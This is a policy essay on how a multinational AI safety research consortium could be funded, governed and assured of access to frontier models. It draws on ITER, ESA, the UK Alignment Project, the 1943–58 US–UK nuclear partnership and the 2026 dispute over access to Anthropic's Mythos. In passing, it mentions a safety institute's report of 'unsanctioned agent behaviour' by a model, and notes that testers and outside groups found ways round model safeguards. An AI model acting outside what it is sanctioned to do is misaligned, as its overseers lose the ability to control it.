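Ho and colleagues made this distinction in their plan for the AI Safety Project, but it is hard to apply to safety methods that also make a model more useful.

ITER's distinction between research and commercial use also works badly for safety methods. A method that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack does the most good in a commercial product, where ITER's rules would let the owner charge for it. A consortium should grant a free licence to use these methods to make any model safer, including commercial models, and let the owner charge for other uses, such as selling a testing service.

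### Industrial return

Governments also compare what they pay with the contracts their companies receive. Programmes measure this industrial return with a coefficient:

return coefficient = member's share of contracts ÷ member's share of payments

A member that pays 20% of the budget and whose companies win 17% of the contracts has a coefficient of 17/20, or 0.85. If the budget is €1 billion, the member pays €200 million and its companies receive €170 million. They would need another €30 million in contracts to bring the coefficient to 1.

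The European Space Agency (ESA) treats a ratio of 1 as the ideal for every member. Its governing council sets a lower limit, which under the agency's convention cannot be less than 0.8, and ESA steers work towards countries that fall behind. It weights contracts by their technological interest, so routine work counts for less.

CERN has a milder rule. It normally buys supplies from the lowest bidder that meets the specification. But if that bidder's goods come from a country with a good return, a bidder from a country with a poor return can win the contract by matching the lowest price, provided its original bid was no more than 20% higher. For example, if the lowest bid is 1 million francs, a firm that bid 1.15 million may win by lowering its price to 1 million. CERN pays no more for that contract, though companies that lose after making the lowest bid may eventually stop bidding.

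ESA's approach can cost more, because the agency may have to choose a weaker supplier or add a subcontractor to satisfy a government. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi recommended phasing the rule out. Its defenders reply that finance ministers approve the payments because the money is spent in their own countries, so a more efficient agency might also have a much smaller budget. Both claims are plausible, and which matters more depends on how many members would cut their contributions without a guaranteed return.

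The guarantee would be hard to honour for frontier AI. Suppose state A pays 70% of the consortium's budget and B, C and D pay 10% each. If 60% of the budget goes to chip and cloud companies in A, and the rest is split among the members in proportion to their payments, A receives 88% of the budget and has a coefficient of 1.26. B, C and D receive 4% each and have a coefficient of 0.4. To reach even 0.8, the three would together need 24% of the budget, or three-fifths of everything not spent on computing, and the consortium would end up choosing its software engineers and evaluators largely by nationality.

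B, C and D would do better to ask for a return in knowledge. The members could count research posts, hours of white-box access and places on project teams, and correct any imbalance. This would suit a safety consortium better than counting contracts, because the consortium exists to produce findings rather than to support industry.

### What ITER paid for dividing the work

ITER's members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in components rather than cash. Each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided many of the important parts among several countries. The steel vacuum vessel, for example, has nine sectors that must fit together precisely. Europe was to make seven and South Korea two. When Europe fell behind schedule, South Korea took over two of its sectors.

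The arrangement also made design changes difficult. If the central organisation found that a component needed altering, the member making that component would have to pay for the change and so had a reason to resist it. In 2015, nine years after signing the agreement, the members agreed to create a common reserve fund to pay for such changes.

In 2006, ITER's members expected to switch on their fusion reactor in 2016 and to spend around €5 billion building it. Under the plan ITER presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and most estimates of the cost exceed €20 billion. CERN bought most of the parts for its Large Hadron Collider itself and started the collider in 2008, about three years later than planned.

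The comparison supports central purchasing, but it can't show how much of ITER's delay came from dividing the work. Nobody had built a fusion machine of that size, whereas CERN had decades of experience with accelerators. The pandemic and the French nuclear regulator also delayed ITER. Some of its worst defects, such as misshapen welding edges on the first vessel sectors, arose in parts that one country supplied. The dispute over design changes is better evidence, because it followed directly from how the members paid.

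Splitting the work also had the benefit of spreading knowledge more widely than a single cheap supplier would have. Companies in six ITER members learned to make the superconductor for the project's largest magnets.

An AI consortium could tolerate much less delay than ITER, because its chips would be out of date within a few years. It should buy computing centrally and divide only the work that institutes in different countries can do without waiting for one another, such as writing test tasks in their own languages. Members should pay mainly in cash, so that management can change a plan without asking a government to pay for the change.

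### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest working example of governments and AI companies jointly paying for safety research. It has no laboratory of its own and supports research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on keeping those systems under human control.

The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded 60 grants in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the institute's parent department, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, British research funders, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, venture investors, and the large technology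 companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and chose 60 projects, with an average grant of about £450,000. Some of the chosen work is theoretical. For instance, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

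In February DSIT said a second round would open in the summer. By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned around the second round had to look elsewhere. A consortium with a budget fixed for several years could avoid this problem.

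Researchers own what they produce with the grant money. In return, the fund receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). DSIT's standard grant agreement lets the department reproduce, publish and sell the licensed material to support other projects. These terms cover only grants that DSIT pays, and the other funders may set their own.

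The agreement has two weaknesses that a consortium should avoid. First, it defines the licensed material as everything the recipient produces during the funding period. Read literally, this includes a university's unrelated work, which the agreement elsewhere treats as background property. Second, it leaves background property entirely with its owner and, unlike ITER, does not require the owner to license whatever the results depend on. If a new test runs only on software that the university already owned, DSIT may be unable to use the test despite having a free licence to it.

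The agreement's clauses on property and confidentiality do not require publication. Restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the project, and the institute warned applicants that projects backed by venture capital might face additional limits on commercial or sensitive information. DSIT can publish the results itself under its licence, but only if it knows about them and chooses to.

**Computing credits.** At the launch of the UK's AI alignment project, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply computing resources. Applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security. Credits are cheaper for a cloud company to give than cash, but they tie researchers to the donor's machines. A team using a company's credits to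 study that company's models should know before it starts what the company can see of its work.

**Selection.** A panel assesses full proposals independently of the researchers who helped applicants prepare them. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits it. OpenAI says that its grant does not influence selection and only pays for more projects that the fund has already vetted. This claim is believable for the first round, because OpenAI's support became public in February 2026, months after the application deadline. It would be less reassuring for a later round that OpenAI had helped to fund from the start.

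Personal ties are another route to influence. Zico Kolter, one of the fund's expert advisers, sits on OpenAI's board, and another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Advisers also have ties to non-profits. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest during the review, but it did not explain in its grant announcement how it handled this one. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few senior experts, and it does not prove that the choices were unfair.

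Companies still play a modest part in the fund. They provide money, computing power and credits for using their models, but the fund does not promise researchers the weights of a frontier model or a version with its safeguards off. The Alignment Project is therefore evidence that rival companies will pay into a common fund led by a government, but it does not show whether they would share that deeper access to their models, which a consortium needs most.

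### Whether companies should be members

One argument for admitting companies is that they can show researchers their models' weights, training data and the earlier versions in which a fault first appeared. Their engineers can also explain in an afternoon why they trained a model in a certain way, which outsiders might take months to work out. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, while independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

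Companies also have to apply the findings. A method that works in a university may be too slow or expensive for a service with millions of users, and engineers from X could point this out early. They may also be more willing to adopt a method they helped develop.

Critics fear that companies would steer the research. A company might support work on criminals who misuse its models but resist a study of whether its own training teaches models to deceive. If its representatives helped set the priorities, researchers might never propose that study, and the company wouldn't need to suppress it. The company could also withhold its newest model and offer last year's, while advertising its membership as proof that it takes safety seriously.

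Membership could also give a company an advantage over its competitors. Its staff might hear of a weakness in a competitor's model before it was fixed, or start using a new method months before a small developer read about it. They would get to know the best young researchers and could hire them.

The argument for admitting companies is a good reason to sign binding agreements with them, but a weak reason to give them votes. A company's model weights are equally useful whether or not it helps choose the research programme. Governments can also buy access or, in some cases, demand it, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. They cannot easily buy or demand candour, such as an engineer's warning that a planned test will miss the real problem. A company that takes part willingly is more likely to offer it.

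Associate status would suit companies better than full membership. They could send staff to working groups and comment on plans, while governments and independent scientists made the decisions. Europe's new EFAI laboratory, whose founding partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, will have to choose between the two in its charter.

### Four rules for company participation

**Companies can fund research without a vote on it.** The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the effects of air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. About half its core funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines, but an independent committee chooses the research. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that broadly confirmed a Harvard study linking fine particles to early death, although industry groups had attacked the original study.

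A company without a vote can still threaten to stop paying. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, enough for around 12 average grants. A consortium could protect its budget by limiting each company's share and collecting several years' money in advance, but a company could still disrupt the research by closing access to its model. The Boston institute can measure exhaust fumes without a carmaker's permission, whereas an AI consortium often needs the developer's help to study a model. Each company should agree in writing which models it will provide, at what level of access and for how long, before anyone announces that it has joined.

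Competing companies should receive general findings on the same day, and smaller developers should be able to join for a fee proportional to their revenue. DSIT's licence clause doesn't require equal access, so the department could give a result to one company and not another. Faults in a particular model should be reported to its owner first, because telling every company at once would be dangerous. Equal access could also be unfair if one company submits its newest model for testing and a competitor learns from its mistakes without contributing anything. Companies should see detailed results from competitors' models only if they have submitted comparable models of their own.

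Competition law limits what companies may exchange in any case. They would have to keep prices, customers and release dates out of the consortium's meetings.

Experts should declare their jobs, shares, research grants and recent consulting work. DSIT's agreement requires grant recipients to have procedures for managing conflicts, and the same duty should apply to those who award the grants. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, so an adviser who sits on an AI company's board should also leave the room when the committee discusses a study of that company's models or a competitor's. Excluding everyone with ties to a company would go too far, since it would remove many of the people who know how frontier models work.

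Interests can also change during a project. DSIT can end a grant if a takeover of the recipient raises national security concerns. A consortium should have the same right if one company buys a start-up that is testing another company's model.

**A duty to publish** would do the most to stop a company from hiding an unwelcome finding, but it could also discourage companies from submitting models. The consortium can reduce this problem by setting the questions, methods and publication date before a test begins, before the company knows whether the results will embarrass it. The duty should also cover tests that find nothing wrong, because readers cannot judge three published failures without knowing whether researchers ran five tests or fifty.

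The consortium would still withhold dangerous details, but it should publish that it ran the test and why it withheld them. Start-ups funded by private investors may object that early publication would help competitors copy their products. The consortium could give them a few months to file a patent before publication, as universities commonly do for their industrial partners, as long as the free licence for making models safer still applied.

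## Whether access granted by a dominant power can be relied on

A company can honour an access agreement only as long as its government lets it. States B, C and D might spend years building tools and training staff around company X's models or state A's chips and then lose access to them, as Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after helping to pay for it.

### How the fear of losing access weakens cooperation

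A partner that fears losing access acts differently even if its access is never withdrawn. Suppose B can spend €10 million on tools to study the inner workings of X's newest model. The findings are worth €16 million to B if its access lasts and €2 million if it ends early. Spending the same money on tools for open models would yield findings worth €12 million whatever A does. X's model is the better choice only if B puts the chance of losing access below about 29%. If B puts it at 30%, it will study the less useful open models, even if A never intended to cut it off.

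A could also exploit its position without cutting anyone off. Once B has spent the €10 million, losing access would cost it €14 million, so A could demand concessions worth, say, €7 million for letting the work continue. B would be left with €9 million, less than it spent, so it will not start if it expects such a demand. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A also loses if it wanted the findings, which gives a dominant power its own reason to make promises it cannot easily break.

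An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about the current one. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left the institute out of the tests of the next version, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The reporting does not connect the two events, but an institute deciding what to publish next cannot be sure they are unrelated.

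### Britain's nuclear partnership, 1943 to 1958

The best-known case of a partner losing access is Britain during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build a bomb, and the British government responded coolly to an American offer of a joint project. By early 1943 the American project had overtaken Britain's, and the Americans had stopped sharing most of their information.

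Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to obtain the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information to a third country. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders privately agreed to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat, until both chose to end it.

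Roosevelt died the following April. Most members of Congress knew nothing of either agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The Act prohibited Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. In March 1946, the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had strengthened support for a strict law.

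Britain could still bargain because it shared control of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States take the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it received technical information on a limited list of subjects that excluded weapons design. British ministers had decided a year earlier to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. It tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. Congress then amended the law, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that is still in force.

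This history shows that an agreement between two leaders may not survive a new president and a legislature that does not know about it. It also suggests that a partner can regain access by developing the capability on its own. The 1958 amendment allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress, and at the time only Britain had.

But one case cannot prove that the British bomb restored the cooperation. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had alarmed Congress, and American secrecy had protected less since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. France tested a bomb in 1960 and did not receive a comparable agreement. The comparison with AI is also limited because AI changes much faster. Britain's bomb was still useful after the almost six years it took to go from decision to test, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Mythos within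 five months.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic's AI model Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave a preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The only recipient outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues reported for Bloomberg in *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (2026) that Canada, the European Union, Japan and other governments asked for access to protect their financial systems.

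In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, and the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* attributed the objection to security concerns. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

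A month later Anthropic nevertheless offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. In early June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to DCOD's *Claude Mythos s'ouvre à l'Europe et accélère la chasse aux bugs* (2026). HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reported that the company needed the American government's permission to make the European offer. The EU and Anthropic still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems the company would receive in return.

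On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered it to keep both from all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so a consortium could not have preserved its foreign researchers' access by posting them to Anthropic's offices.

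Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* later reported that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no reason. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

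According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when Glasswing's foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the European Commission confirmed that the agency was testing the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency would not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, instead say that Europe got access on 2 June and regained it at the beginning of July. Those dates are hard to reconcile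 with the Commission's statement, and Mythos 5 was not released until 9 June. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey may have counted the offer as access.

In the same month, Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, although it gave comparable American organisations access. It did not explain why. According to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's summary of a Financial Times report, some British officials suspected that the American government had requested this, but nobody had confirmed it. By 25 September, the institute was at risk of losing early access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

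Anthropic made some of these decisions and the American government made others. In April Anthropic chose the recipients and the White House objected informally. In June the Commerce Department issued a legal order. In early September Anthropic held back a model for undisclosed reasons, and later that month the American government reportedly told two companies to withhold theirs. A contract with Anthropic alone would have covered only some of these decisions.

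### How access differed between institutes

| Body | Mythos preview (April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government | Some agencies had access | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | Comparable American organisations had access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | No access before release |
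| ENISA | No access | Access to Mythos 5 by 10 September | No access |

According to HWSW, Anthropic had shared Mythos only with the United States and Britain when it made its offer to the EU. The other eight members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes therefore had no access to the model that worried their governments most.

The British institute probably did better because it had more to offer. Its staff helped Anthropic look for ways round Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the company did not have to discover some weaknesses in public. The institute also had a relationship with OpenAI, and had tested that company's GPT-6 Astra days before Anthropic left the institute out. Its usefulness gained it early access but did not guarantee that the access would continue.

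ENISA's access also differed in purpose from the access safety researchers need. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, Project Glasswing's rules let participants use Mythos only for defence, such as finding flaws in their own software. Participants may share what they find with outsiders. These terms suit an agency that protects hospitals and power grids, but a safety researcher studying whether the model deceives its testers would need permission to study the model itself.

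### The American government's reasons

The government had good reasons to be careful. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In June, Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

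Each foreign institute with access is another place from which a model might be stolen, and Americans would be among the victims if it were. The US government also wants time to repair its own systems before a tool for attacking them spreads. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that an executive order in June asked companies to share such models with the government up to 30 days before other partners.

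The June order was still a poor match for the danger, because an American could have used Amazon's method just as well as a foreigner. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also reported that the government's own testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), which suggests that security was not his only concern.

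A consortium can address some of these reasons. If A fears theft, B can accept stricter protection and let A inspect it. If computing power is short, B can pay for more or supply its own. But if A wants to keep its lead over everyone, including its allies, better security will not persuade it.

The law also remains unclear. American export law deals with the transfer of a particular item from one party to another, but Mythos answers questions over the internet. Hoefer asks whether the export is the model's weights, each answer it gives or the ability itself. If each answer counts, A could require a licence for every experiment that B's researchers run on X's machines. Hoefer adds that individual decisions can become a general rule before anyone has debated it.

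### Bargaining for access or depending on it less

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for mid-sized states, argues that they should use what they have, such as chip technology, data or industrial strength, to bargain for access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly recommends that countries with a rare speciality exchange it for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The United Arab Emirates made such a bargain when it offered capital and energy for American data centres and gained access to advanced models.

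Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, replies that such bargains deepen the dependence they are meant to manage. A government that secures good terms for X's models has less reason to pay for an alternative. Its engineers learn X's tools and its ministries build services on them, so the government has less leverage when it negotiates the next agreement. Chatham House concedes part of this, describing alignment with a superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

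Much depends on whether the weaker side can withdraw its contribution as quickly as X can close an account. B cannot take back money it has put into a data centre in A, but a company like ASML can stop delivering and maintaining its machines. Britain's uranium bargain of 1948 supports Caffarra's view, since Britain gave up a right of consent and got little in return. A bargain that made each shipment conditional on A providing access might have worked better.

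Bargaining can also provoke retaliation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that the United States could attach conditions to chip licences, put pressure on allies through security ties, or restrict trade in semiconductors. It therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to threaten to withhold their supplies, and to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. This approach differs less from a threat than it seems to, because mutual dependence restrains a country only if that country thinks its supplies could stop.

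Brookings and Chatham House both recommend using several suppliers and keeping some capacity at home. Brookings suggests stockpiling advanced chips, using software that can move between providers, and keeping open models as a fallback. Chatham House also recommends that governments set money aside and agree terms with a replacement supplier before they need one.

Having several suppliers gives little protection if they all answer to the same government. In September 2026 Britain's institute stood to lose early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models at the same time. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American export rules, as Brookings acknowledges. Testing is even harder to protect, because testers can't find out what Mythos does by studying another company's model.

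Independence may also have diplomatic consequences. In August Reuters described a draft State Department letter saying that governments could not combine membership of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was apparently aimed at China's rival AI organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China, which could include a research consortium of mid-sized states.

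Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that access gives a country no say in how a company trains its models or how fast it develops them. They therefore propose that mid-sized states build models together. For safety research, combining the two approaches seems better. A consortium can use the dominant power's models for questions it can study only on them, and run its long experiments on models whose weights it holds.

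### Contract terms that could make access more reliable

A contract between B and X would not stop A's government from ordering X to break it, and X would normally have to obey. A's government should therefore sign as well, and its legislature should approve the agreement, which Congress did not do in 1943. Even that would not fully guarantee access, since American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. But good terms can make withdrawal slower and more expensive, and leave the partners with something if it happens.

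The agreement could guarantee access for a fixed period and require a payment if access ends early. In the example of B's €10 million project, a payment of €7 million would make X's model the better choice for B even if B saw a 50% chance of losing access. A bank outside A should hold the money from the start, because a government that breaks its promise of access may also refuse to pay.

The guarantee also has to cover new versions, or X could keep its word and leave B with an obsolete model. For example, ENISA received Mythos 5 after Mythos 5.1 had been released. B could ask to receive each new model within 30 days of A's own institute receiving it. A could then still examine models first, as it wishes, and B would notice if A stopped sharing.

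Notice before withdrawal would let researchers finish their tests and save their records. The June order gave Anthropic's customers no warning. Three months' notice would be reasonable in a political or commercial dispute, but A could not accept it if someone in B were stealing the weights. The agreement could let A suspend access at once for 14 days if it explained the danger to a security-cleared official in B. After that, A would have to restore access or persuade an independent panel that the danger continued. The June 2026 controls lasted 18 days, so the American government would have had to justify only the last four to the panel. The much longer delay for foreign users of Mythos 5 would have been harder to defend.

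A third party could also hold a copy of the model. Software companies already use this arrangement, called escrow, to protect customers if a supplier goes out of business. X could give an encrypted copy of the weights to an institution in a neutral country and divide the key among B, C and D, so that any two of them could decrypt the copy if A broke the agreement. If A's consent were also required, A could break the agreement and then block access to the copy.

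X and A would have good reason to refuse this for a new model. The copy would be another target for thieves, and B and C could claim a breach to obtain the weights. Lutnick's letter also covered re-export from one foreign country to another, so the holder might break American law by releasing the copy. Escrow is more realistic for models that are a year or two old. By then an open model may be equally capable, but researchers would still need the original to finish or repeat experiments begun on it.

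Shared control of a computing site would protect work in progress. Under Haydn Belfield's design for multiparty control, a training run starts only if every party approves it, which would give A a veto. To guard against withdrawal of access, the members could reverse this rule once a project had started, so that it continued for its agreed term unless three of the four members voted to stop it. A would keep its right to a 14-day emergency suspension.

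The site's location would matter more than the votes, because whoever hosts the machines can cut off the power or lock the doors regardless of the charter. If the only site were in A, the partners' votes would count only as far as A's government allowed. With a second site in B, the partners could at least continue their work on open models and on any weights they already held. X would probably keep its newest model in A, so the partners would still need A's cooperation to study it.
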